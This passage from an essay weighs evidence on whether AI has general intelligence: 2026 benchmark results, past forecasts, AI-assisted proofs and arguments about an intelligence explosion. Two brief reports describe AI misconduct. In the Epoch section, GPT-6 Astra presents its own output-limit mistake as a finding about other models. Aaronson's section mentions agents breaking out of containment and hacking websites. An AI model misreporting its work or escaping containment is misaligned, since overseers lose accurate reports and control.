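This is still a plan, and the paper includes profiles only of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the existing tests for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. Critics say machines lack most of these abilities, and the gaps in testing help explain why there is so little evidence about them. The paper covers the body only briefly, with one line on motor control and a short note on touch, smell and temperature. It also leaves researchers to decide which tools a machine may use in each test.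 If a machine can search the internet, for example, a test of its memory for historical events becomes a test of how well it searches.

### Humanity's First Exam

Several of the same researchers worked on a narrower test that does have results, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It contains 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three variants that need the same ability but change details such as names or layout.

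The team kept an original question only if at least three out of four people solved it without tools and at least one of five AI models got it wrong at least once. Variants also had to cause at least one error. This selection favours people, so the results do not measure how often models fail at easy questions in general.

The team then tested 18 models, most of them released after the questions were written. It asked each question six times. From the results, it estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on all four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers.

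| | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (ninth) | 93.4% | 73.7% |

The top five averaged 86% when they had to be consistent. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been random, it would have gotten 16 answers in a row right only about 70% of the time. It did much better because most of its errors were on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always failed, and half from questions it sometimes answered correctly.

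On the original questions in the final test, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, below the best models' scores on a single try. Nobody measured how often a person would get all 16 answers right. If people erred at random at the same rate, they would get all 16 right only 21% of the time, though real people would probably repeat many of their answers, right and wrong. The 86% therefore shows that the best models are less reliable than their single-try scores suggest, but not that they are less reliable than people.

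People and models differed most clearly in what they found difficult. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misperceiving a picture, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting. On the original questions, the 18 models averaged 98% in mathematics and rule-following but 83% in vision. People did better in vision (84%) than in mathematics and rule-following (76%), though on a larger, unfiltered set of questions. They did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. More reasoning also helped much less with pictures. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its consistency score by 42 points in mathematics but by only three in vision.

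These results partly support the critics. A model that miscounts mugs may have a poor grasp of physical objects, or it may only see badly. Only four of the 136 groups test common sense and basic physics directly. As for flexibility, in about 8% of wrong answers the model missed a changed detail and solved the well-known version of a puzzle, or accepted a false premise. People make this kind of mistake too. When one question asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty.

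### Epoch's tests on its own work

Most questions in Humanity's First Exam take a person about a minute, whereas a job combines many abilities over hours or days. Epoch AI therefore tested models on work that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Six models attempted 11 tasks in the first round in October 2026 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the same requirements they would apply to a human employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

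Newer models did no better by the strict employee standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November test met it on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

The models did better at well-defined work such as coding than at tasks that needed judgement. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In November, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. These findings are better evidence of poor metacognition than the chess page, because the models are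 current and the tasks are real.

That no model passed any task also depends on which tasks Epoch included. Hong and colleagues had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If testers drop each task once a model masters it, models will always fail the tasks that remain. Epoch also applies the standard of a specialist research group, which most adults in Burnell and colleagues' representative sample would presumably fail to meet. The test is good evidence that models cannot yet replace these employees, but weak evidence that they are below human level in general.

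Freelance work offers a broader sample. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an index of freelance projects in fields such as architecture and animation. Human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's. The newest models match or beat the professional on substantially more projects than earlier models did.

### Strange intelligence

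Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 points on Epoch's work, but trailed it by 19 on the consistency score in Humanity's First Exam. There may be no single answer to which of them is more intelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think the same is true of minds in general, and reject the linear model of intelligence, which ranks all minds on one scale.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object, among other things, to using people as the standard. Apes presumably have general intelligence, although they are bad at spelling, and nobody proposes them as the measure of AGI. People learn language easily but find abstract logic hard, and they have very small working memories. A test based on what people do well will make people look general and other minds look narrow. A dolphin, they add, could make the same mistake about us if it judged our abilities in the sea.

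Their deeper objection is that there may be no single quantity to measure. General intelligence covers many goals and situations, and a tester has to decide which to include and how much each counts. Equally plausible scoring systems might therefore give the same machine precise but very different scores.

A small example shows how this can happen. The scores are invented and out of 100.

| | Person | Machine |
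|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40 | 95 |
| Written knowledge | 50 | 90 |
| Visual perception | 90 | 65 |
| Learning over months | 80 | 30 |
| **Average with equal weights** | **65** | **70** |
| **Average with weights of 20%, 20%, 30% and 30%** | **69** | **65.5** |

The scores don't determine how much weight each ability should get. Equal weights seem fair, and they put the machine ahead. An employer who wants a colleague to learn a job on a building site might reasonably give vision and learning enough extra weight to put the person ahead. If the weights for mathematics and written knowledge are equal to each other, and so are those for vision and learning, the machine wins whenever the first pair has more than about 44% of the total weight.

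Definitions of AGI differ in a similar way. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compared several of them using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Current systems counted as AGI under a definition based on performance, but not under one based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. One person did the scoring, but the disagreement does not depend on fine details, because the definitions measure different things.

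Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence", meaning that it has superhuman abilities but also fails in ways few people would, sometimes within the same field. They expect this to continue, and think such uneven machines are much more likely than a superintelligence that beats people at virtually everything. They argue that people will probably stay better at some things as long as machines are built differently from us.

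That prediction does not follow from rejecting the linear model. In the example, the ranking can change only because the person and the machine are each better at something. If the machine scored higher on all four abilities, it would rank first under any weights. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence describes roughly this case, so it makes sense without a single scale. Whether people keep some advantages depends on future engineering, and a difference in design does not guarantee that they will.

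The objection is stronger against Good's step from a lizard to a baby Newton. If there are many separate abilities, progress in one does not guarantee progress in the others, so anyone who predicts superintelligence has to explain why all of them would improve.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

AI models' scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Epoch uses this to combine many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November.

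The method resembles one that psychologists use to score exams, called item response theory. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and predicts

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−a(C − D)</sup>)

where a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and a that bring the predictions as close as possible to the real scores. Suppose that a is 0.1, an easier benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a harder one has a difficulty of 170. A model with a capability of 160 should score 73% on the easier benchmark and 27% on the harder one, while a model at 170 should score 88% and 50%. Because the benchmarks share a scale, Epoch can compare models that took different tests, and can follow progress after the older benchmarks become too easy.

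If such a fit is good, one number predicts much of how a model will do on these benchmarks. This is evidence that models' abilities are related, but it does not show that the models have a single underlying ability. One number would also predict much of a child's height, vocabulary and running speed, because all three increase with age. Similarly, developers have been adding computing power and training data and improving their models at many tasks at once.

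The fit also hides differences between models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but on software engineering alone it gives Astra 164 and Fable 167. Small leads are also unstable, since Mantell and Stewart's October newsletter put Fable 5.1 at 166.

The index reflects only abilities that some benchmark measures, so it misses any weakness in lasting learning that no benchmark covers. The two models at the top of the index in November both failed every task in Epoch's work test. Even if the index ranked language models perfectly, people might not belong on the same scale.

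### Odd failures and brilliant successes

Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that neither one bizarre mistake nor one excellent score is enough to settle whether a machine has general intelligence. They compare machines' mistakes to optical illusions. People misjudge the length of lines in certain drawings, which would look foolish to a creature that judged them correctly, but nobody thinks this disproves human intelligence.

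Kelly and colleagues' data support the first half of this conclusion. When one of the 12 best models made an error in a group of four similar questions, it usually answered the other three correctly on every try. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, but they made few errors on the other three. A tester who tried only that variant might have concluded that the models could not do spatial reasoning.

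A pattern of failures is stronger evidence. If a model fails many versions of a task, in different formats and on repeated tries, it probably lacks the ability the task requires. A single kind of failure can also matter a lot in practice, whatever it shows about intelligence. A pharmacist who wants a machine to count pills has good reason to reject one that miscounts, even if it can prove theorems.

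AI systems' proofs of famous conjectures are excellent evidence of mathematical ability, which could be dangerous or useful on its own. But they are weak evidence that the same systems can manage a project or learn a job over several months. Someone who infers superintelligence from the proofs needs separate evidence of those abilities.

Some researchers want to stop measuring AI by its likeness to people. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, an AI research centre at the University of Cambridge, describes a proposal that seven researchers published in *Science* in August. One of them, Griffiths, also helped develop the idea of cognitive dark matter. The group argues that the Turing test still influences how people think about AGI and superintelligence, and that AI does not progress along a single scale. They would instead ask whether a system has the right strengths and weaknesses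 for a particular role, whether working with it makes people more capable or more dependent, and whether its use benefits society as a whole.

These questions are more useful to a school choosing a tutoring program than whether the program resembles a human teacher. Comparisons with people would still be necessary in the debate about superintelligence, because superintelligence is defined as performing far better than people.

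## How past predictions have fared

People have predicted human-level machines since the 1950s, and many of the dates they gave have passed. Each forecast depended on a premise about human intelligence, so a failed forecast is evidence about that premise. Optimists and sceptics have both often been wrong, but in different ways.

### Three optimistic forecasts

In a talk in November 1957, Herbert Simon said that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn and that create". He predicted that within ten years computers would win the world chess championship and discover and prove an important new theorem. His main evidence was the Logic Theorist, a program he had written with Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw, which proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*. Simon assumed that people solve problems by using rules of thumb to search through possibilities. If so,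 a program that did this in logic already had the essentials of thought.

A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra from the 1930s. Simon also predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. When that deadline arrived, he was lecturing on programs that could each do only one task, such as playing chess or diagnosing diseases.

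Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". Mitchell (2023), in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, takes a generation to be about 30 years, which puts the deadline in 1997. Minsky thought the mind was a collection of mechanisms, none of them mysterious, and his students had already written one program that solved calculus problems and another that solved picture analogies from intelligence tests. Yet in 1997 no program could hold a sensible conversation or reliably name the objects in an ordinary photograph.

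Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar mistake in 2016. He said that people should stop training radiologists because neural networks would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. He assumed that a radiologist's job consists mainly of reading scans, but radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, discuss results with other doctors and deal with cases unlike any they have seen. Programs did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but in 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training posts. Hinton said that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

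### Moravec's paradox

All three men saw a machine succeed at something people find hard and expected the easier things to follow. In 1988 Hans Moravec observed that the opposite tends to happen, a pattern now called Moravec's paradox. Engineers had found it fairly easy to make computers play draughts or do well on intelligence tests, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move.

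Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to improve how animals see and move, so people do both without noticing. Abstract reasoning is recent, so people do it slowly and with effort. People judge a task's difficulty by the effort they feel, which is a poor guide to the computation it requires. Minsky similarly wrote in 1986 that "we're least aware of what our minds do best".

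The paradox is a warning about one inference, and it has exceptions. Since 2012 machines have learned to recognise objects and hold conversations, both of which people find easy. The pattern may also seem stronger than it is, because tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as remembering a short list, attract no attention. But it still appears in Humanity's First Exam, the test of easy questions, where the models made most of their errors in looking at pictures and very few in mathematics.

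### Dreyfus on chess and intuition

Hubert Dreyfus saw the optimists' mistake early, arguing in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, that human experts do not work through possibilities by rule. A chess master sees at once which part of the board matters and only then calculates. Programs that followed explicit rules lacked this ability, so Dreyfus expected their early successes to lead nowhere. He mocked the chess programs of the time, one of which had lost to a ten-year-old. In 1967 he lost to a new program, Mac Hack. He protested that he had described only the programs that existed when he wrote.

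Dreyfus was right that the programs of the 1960s would not grow into general intelligence. Researchers spent decades trying to write down common sense as rules, with little success. But he was wrong about chess, where machines made up for their lack of intuition with speed. Later machines acquired something that resembles intuition. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network that chooses its move without searching ahead, and it played fast chess online at grandmaster level. This supports Dreyfus's view that strong play does not require working through possibilities, and counts against the idea that a computer cannot play that way.

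His claim about people, however, agrees with Simon's own finding that chess masters examine only about 100 branches, although Simon thought that recognising patterns was itself a kind of computation. A chess program's victory could not settle that dispute, because winning does not show how people play.

### What Marcus, Davis and Pinker expected of larger models

In 2020 the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a list of GPT-3's errors. In one example, a person adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued the story with the drinker's death. Marcus and Davis took these errors as evidence that the model had no understanding of how the world works, and argued that training bigger models on more text would not fix this.

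In June 2022, the psychologist Steven Pinker agreed with them in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, a debate hosted by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Pinker separated two questions that people often confuse. The scientific question is whether human language works the way GPT-3 does, and the engineering question is whether larger models of the same kind would produce better AI.

On the scientific question, Pinker argued that GPT-3 needs far more words than any child hears, and that a half-trained model's output looks nothing like baby talk. He added that children need other people in a way the model does not, since hearing children of deaf parents do not learn to speak from radio or television. On the engineering question, he doubted that each new model would avoid the blunders of the one before. He also said that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs,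 except as a demonstration, and attributed this to the program having no way to represent what anyone intends.

In 2022 Marcus and Davis offered Elon Musk a bet that by the end of 2029 no AI would manage three of five tasks: follow a film, follow a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a layperson's description, and turn any written mathematical proof into a form a computer can check. In December of that year Marcus also predicted that GPT-4 would still invent facts and reason unreliably.

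| Claim | What it is about | How it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models will go on making the blunders that Marcus and Davis listed | Performance | Failed, though models make other mistakes |
| Such programs are of no real use for email or legal briefs | Performance | Failed |
| GPT-4 will still invent facts | Performance | Held |
| No AI will do three of the five tasks by the end of 2029 | Performance | Undecided, with the task about proofs close to done |
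| Human language does not work as GPT-3 does | Humanlike process | Not tested by any of these results |

One event illustrates both the second and third rows. In 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers who had filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. People had begun to use language models for real legal work, and the models still made things up.

Marcus could fairly object to the first row. Besides enlarging their models, developers rewarded the models for correct answers, gave them time to reason and connected them to other software. Marcus had long argued that neural networks would need help from programs that handle symbols by rule. So the forecast that the blunders would continue was wrong, but the narrower claim that size alone would not fix them was never tested on its own.

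### The mathematics of 2026

In a reply to Pinker, Aaronson said that original mathematical proofs were one thing that would show, by the end of the decade, how far language models could go. In July 2025, several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) explains that the result shocked mathematicians but did not necessarily mean that AI would contribute to research, since Olympiad problems have known answers.

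*Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that by August 2026, people using AI had solved three problems that year from five well-known lists of open problems. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

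Leech, Fraser and Grietzer examined the release in *On mass-produced math* (2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. By the paper's count, 63% of the 372 were fully solved, or about 6% of all the problems the model tried, and another 27% were solved in special cases. At the time, 42% of the results had a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI withdrew three papers and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics. Each result took an average of about three hours of the computing that a ChatGPT subscriber can buy.

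The most surprising result concerned the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. It says that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on the centre line of a vertical strip. Mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a thin sliver at each edge of the strip, but the model ruled them out in an eighth of the strip on each side. "Quasi-Riemann is a result that I thought was complete science fiction", wrote the mathematician Tim Santens in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026).

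Six weeks later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the whole hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked it within a day. They confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that the code compiles. They used two independent tools to make sure the code proves that statement and no other. They also ran the proof through several separately written checkers, in case one had a bug.

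The third result comes from theoretical computer science. The determinant of a square table of numbers combines products of its entries, adding some and subtracting others. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad − bc. The permanent uses the same products but adds them all, giving ad + bc. A computer can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly, but the best known method for the permanent of an n-by-n table takes about 2<sup>n</sup> steps. In the 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications computes the permanent. This conjecture, written VP ≠ VNP, is an algebraic analogue of the belief that NP-hard problems have no fast solution.

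On 23 November Anthropic released a proof of it, and OpenAI released another the same day. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the size of circuit that Anthropic's proof shows to be necessary. Leaving out an unknown constant, it is

e<sup>(ln n)<sup>4/3</sup></sup> = n<sup>(ln n)<sup>1/3</sup></sup>

The exponent in this expression keeps growing as n increases, unlike the fixed exponent in a polynomial such as n<sup>3</sup>, so the expression eventually overtakes every polynomial. The exponent grows very slowly, from about 1.9 when n is a thousand to 3.0 when n is a trillion. The proof therefore settles Valiant's question but leaves a huge gap between the smallest circuit that might work and the 2<sup>n</sup> steps of the best known method.

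In early December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, mathematicians and machines had resolved 32 in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for one year was four.

### Which doubts the proofs remove

The proofs refute the idea that a language model can only repeat what it has read, since nobody had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for it to read. They also count against van Rooij and colleagues' 2024 claim that the performance of AI systems "cannot scale up", because in mathematics it did. The octopus argument's prediction that systems trained on text will fail at anything new looks even weaker.

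The December count does not support the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. A sceptic might suspect this because one exception is enough to refute a general claim and a fast machine can try many candidates, while a proof must cover every case. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The figure for OpenAI's October release was 21%.

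Others say that the models only recombine existing ideas, and this objection has some merit. The mathematician Roman Sauer found that two of the October solutions used a trick from his own work, replacing a geometric shape with an object from another branch of mathematics. But he called the solutions "deeply creative" because the two problems were so different, and he remarked that mathematicians also reuse a few tricks again and again. Dismissing the models' work for this kind of recombination would therefore mean dismissing the work of most mathematicians.

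Doubts that AI can do mathematics without human help have a better basis. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge's proof took months of work guided by an expert, so it is evidence of what a mathematician and a model can do together. The October results needed much less help, but people still chose the problems. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) reports being about 50% more productive at mathematics with AI. Dynomight says the gain is not larger because AI is good at some parts of the work and still bad at others.

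The proofs also do not show that the machine's methods are humanlike. Alpöge's proof ran to more than 250,000 pages when written out in ordinary prose. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide to it, written with the help of three AI systems, but it still relies on 13 statements that it does not prove. A proof that no person has yet understood is poor evidence for step 2, the claim of a shared ability. The proofs are also not evidence against Pinker's point about how children learn to talk. They do not test his argument that science has to wait for experiments, because mathematicians can check a proof without running one.

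The proofs matter more for step 4, the move to superintelligence, because they show machines surpassing the best people in a field that people regard as the height of intellect. But success of this kind misled Simon and Minsky about how soon machines would manage the easier tasks.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Asking many experts at once might produce better predictions. In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied, about 15% of those contacted. They asked some respondents when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", assuming that scientific work continued without major disruption. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047, compared with 2060 when the same question was asked a year earlier.

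Other respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years after the 2047 date for every task. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Because the wording changed the answer so much, neither date deserves much confidence.

A survey by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, reported in March 2025, asked about methods instead of dates. Of its 475 respondents, mostly academics, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Both surveys came before the mathematics of 2026, which might have surprised respondents as much as it surprised mathematicians. In an earlier survey by Grace's team, in 2016, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would routinely produce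 publishable mathematics by around 2060. That forecast now looks decades too late, although the question also required the machine to think up the theorems, which the October model did not have to do.

AI researchers know how their systems work, what they cost and how fast they have been improving. But forecasting human-level AI also requires knowing how hard human abilities are to match, and building networks teaches an engineer little about that. Hinton understood image recognition as well as anyone, but he misjudged what radiologists do. Psychologists have the opposite problem. Pinker knew a great deal about how children learn language, but he misjudged what engineers could do without copying how children learn. Simon was an expert in both fields, but he had studied people solving logic and chess problems, the tasks that make human thinking look easiest to reproduce.

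### How much a bad record proves

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Over a third put it about 15 to 25 years away, whether they were made in the 1960s or the 2000s, and experts' predictions were similar to non-experts'. If forecasters had based their dates on evidence, those dates should have become more stable as evidence accumulated.

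In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains that sceptics respond to AI's achievements by naming some new feat that would really change their minds. He recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have said we should be alarmed if AI agents broke out of containment and hacked websites, and if AI solved famous mathematical problems. Both things have since happened. His complaint is fair when somebody promised in advance to be convinced, but changing the test can also be reasonable. Chess turned out not to require general intelligence, and a person who learned this from Deep Blue was right to ask for something else.

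The two records are also hard to compare. A prediction of success "within ten years" can be checked on a known date, but "never" can be proved wrong only if somebody builds the machine. Sceptics who avoid dates will therefore seem to have a better record than they deserve. Optimists who say "eventually" cannot be proved wrong by a missed date either.

A long run of failed predictions is a good reason to distrust the next argument of the same form. When someone argues that a machine has mastered a difficult subject and will therefore soon master everything, a listener can reply that people have been wrong about this since 1957. That reply puts the burden of proof on the forecaster, but it doesn't show that the argument is mistaken. In 2023 Hinton said that machines would become much more intelligent than people. His error about radiologists doesn't make this false, and he may have better reasons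 this time. Similarly, Pinker's misjudgement about legal briefs doesn't weaken Searle's argument about understanding, which includes no prediction about what a machine can write.

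## From human intelligence to the limits of superintelligence

Good predicted that if people build a machine that can design machines better than they can, it will design a better one, which will design a better one again, leading to an intelligence explosion. Nobody has yet built the first such machine, so the absence of an explosion so far does not refute the prediction. People have instead tested it against what they know about intelligence, most of which comes from studying humans and human institutions. Some of their arguments concern how fast machine intelligence could grow, and others how far it could eventually go. These are separate questions, because intelligence that grows slowly could still reach a very high level.

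### Chollet's case against an explosion

In November 2017, two years before he released the ARC puzzles, Chollet published an essay called *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that the idea of an intelligence explosion rests on a misunderstanding of intelligence and of how self-improving systems behave. The next month MIRI (2017), the research institute Yudkowsky founded, published his point-by-point reply.

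Chollet began by denying that general intelligence exists. Since no learner is best across all possible problems (the "no free lunch" theorems), he concluded that every mind is specialised, as human intelligence is for being human. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, since it is built for a body with hands and a moving head.

Aaronson was "profoundly annoyed" by this use of a theorem he considers trivial. Yudkowsky explained the mistake with a coin. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for learning from experience, gives the chance of heads after M heads and N tails as

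(M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule gives heads a 50% chance before any tosses and about a 67% chance after 150 heads and 75 tails. A predictor that always answers 73% does better on a coin with that bias, but badly on most others. A person is more general than Laplace's rule, because a person would notice if heads and tails alternated, while the rule would stay near 50%. None of these predictors can do well on sequences without a pattern, but the real world is full of patterns. One mind can therefore be more general than another in the real world, and the theorem sets no useful limit on how general a mind can be. Chollet's own ARC puzzles later relied on a similar comparison between minds.

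Chollet also argued that intelligence depends on its surroundings. Children who grow up in the wild cannot learn to speak afterwards, and a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had little knowledge to work with. People with very high IQs do not take over the world. He reasoned that no individual could build a superhuman AI, because that takes a whole civilisation with its books, computers and billions of brains, and that a future AI could not build something greater than itself either.

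Yudkowsky replied that Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's, so the small differences between people are weak evidence about a mind that was. By Chollet's reasoning, an observer could have inferred from the cleverest chimpanzees that no human would walk on the Moon. Yudkowsky's main example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go in 2017 by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Within three days it played far better than people, who had built up their skill over many centuries.

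AlphaGo Zero refutes the general claim that a single system cannot outdo the accumulated skill of a civilisation. Yudkowsky asked why building an AI should be different from winning at Go. One answer is that a computer can simulate Go perfectly, so each practice game uses few resources and has a definite result. An AI that redesigns AI can also test many of its ideas quickly, but the tests use scarce computing power, and a machine learning medicine through practice would need real patients. Chollet's point about culture is also weaker now because language models start with more of humanity's written knowledge than anyone could read in a lifetime.

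Chollet bases his argument about pace on the history of science, so it doesn't depend on any theory of the mind. Science is already a self-improving system, because discoveries lead to better instruments and methods. Yet in a 2012 essay he held that scientific progress had been linear, although the resources devoted to it had grown exponentially. In 2017 he added that mathematics was not advancing much faster than in 1920. In an interview for the AI Podcast episode *François Chollet*, he accepted that self-improvement is real but said that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

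Yudkowsky answered that the world economy has grown exponentially despite its bottlenecks. He largely agreed about recent science and blamed badly run human institutions, though he gave little evidence for this. The mathematics of 2026 is a better reply, since famous problems were solved far faster once machines were working on them. So science need not progress at a steady pace, at least in a field where machines can check their own work. But this was not an intelligence explosion, because people were still directing the development of the machines.

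### Trade-offs in evolved minds

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (not the Kelly of Humanity's First Exam) raises a different objection in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium. Like Chilson and Schwitzgebel, he rejects the linear model of intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person can do, so he considers the phrase "smarter than humans" meaningless. He expects engineers to create many new kinds of mind, but none that beats people at everything, because design involves trade-offs, and a tool that does every job will do each one worse than a tool made for that job.

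Kelly also sees no evidence that intelligence can grow without limit. He argues that speed, temperature and every other physical quantity are finite as far as science knows, so intelligence probably is too. He then asks why people could not already be at the maximum. But the existence of a limit doesn't show where it is. Speed is finite, yet light travels about ten million times as fast as a cheetah. It would also be a strange coincidence if evolution, which favours survival and reproduction, had stopped at the highest intelligence that physics allows.

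In *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, the blogger Kaura describes what limited the human brain. A larger brain needs more energy, produces more heat and has to fit through the birth canal. Nerve cells can't shrink much further, because in smaller cells the random opening of ion channels, the pores that control their electrical activity, would set off too many false signals. Data centres also have problems with heat and power, but they can fill several buildings.

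Kaura also answers the writer Erik Hoel, who developed Kelly's point by comparing mental abilities to sliders, where raising one usually lowers others. If abilities worked this way, people who were good at one kind of thinking would tend to be worse at others. In most people, though, abilities rise together, and some savants have an extraordinary talent without any notable loss elsewhere.

Trade-offs in brains are thus poor evidence about trade-offs in machines, but machines have limits too. One of Kaura's readers pointed out that sorting N items takes at least about N × log N operations, and that there is a limit to how much anyone can learn from a fixed set of noisy data. These limits apply to every mind. Computers are much closer than people to the limit on sorting, but children learn to talk from far less language than a machine needs.

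Kelly's trade-off also assumes fixed resources. An engineer with more hardware can keep a general program and add specialised ones for it to use. Bostrom allows a superintelligence to be a network of computers, so a collection of specialised programs could qualify if they worked together as one intellect.

### Bostrom's machine advantages

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists several advantages that machines have over brains. Four of them matter most here.

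| Advantage | Difference between machines and people | What the machine also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A processor runs at billions of cycles a second, while a nerve cell fires at most about 200 times | A program that does not need vastly more steps than a brain |
| Copying | Engineers can duplicate a trained program, while every child has to start learning from the beginning | Enough hardware to run the copies |
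| Memory | A computer can store whole libraries exactly, while people can keep only a few items in mind at once | A program that can find and use what it stores |
| Editing | Engineers can change a program and test the result, while nobody can rewire a brain at will | A way of finding changes that help |

None of these advantages requires a machine to think as people do. A program whose way of proving theorems is unlike any person's is as easy to copy as one that imitates a mathematician. The exception is one version of the argument from speed. Bostrom describes a "speed superintelligence", a mind no cleverer than a person's but much faster, and the simplest example, a computer emulation of a human brain, does assume humanlike thought.

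The advantages do require the machine to be competent already. A pocket calculator would still be a calculator if it ran a billion times faster. But if a machine could do a researcher's job, copying alone would have a huge effect, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, show with an estimate. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day. On a test of AI research tasks, models produced about 5 × 10<sup>5</sup> tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the two gives

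10<sup>13</sup> ÷ (5 × 10<sup>5</sup>) = 2 × 10<sup>7</sup>

or 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level models would cost no more to run than present ones. It also treats the copies as if they were different people, although copies of one model would tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes.

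### How growth depends on r

The simplest model of an intelligence explosion is

dI/dt = k·I<sup>r</sup>

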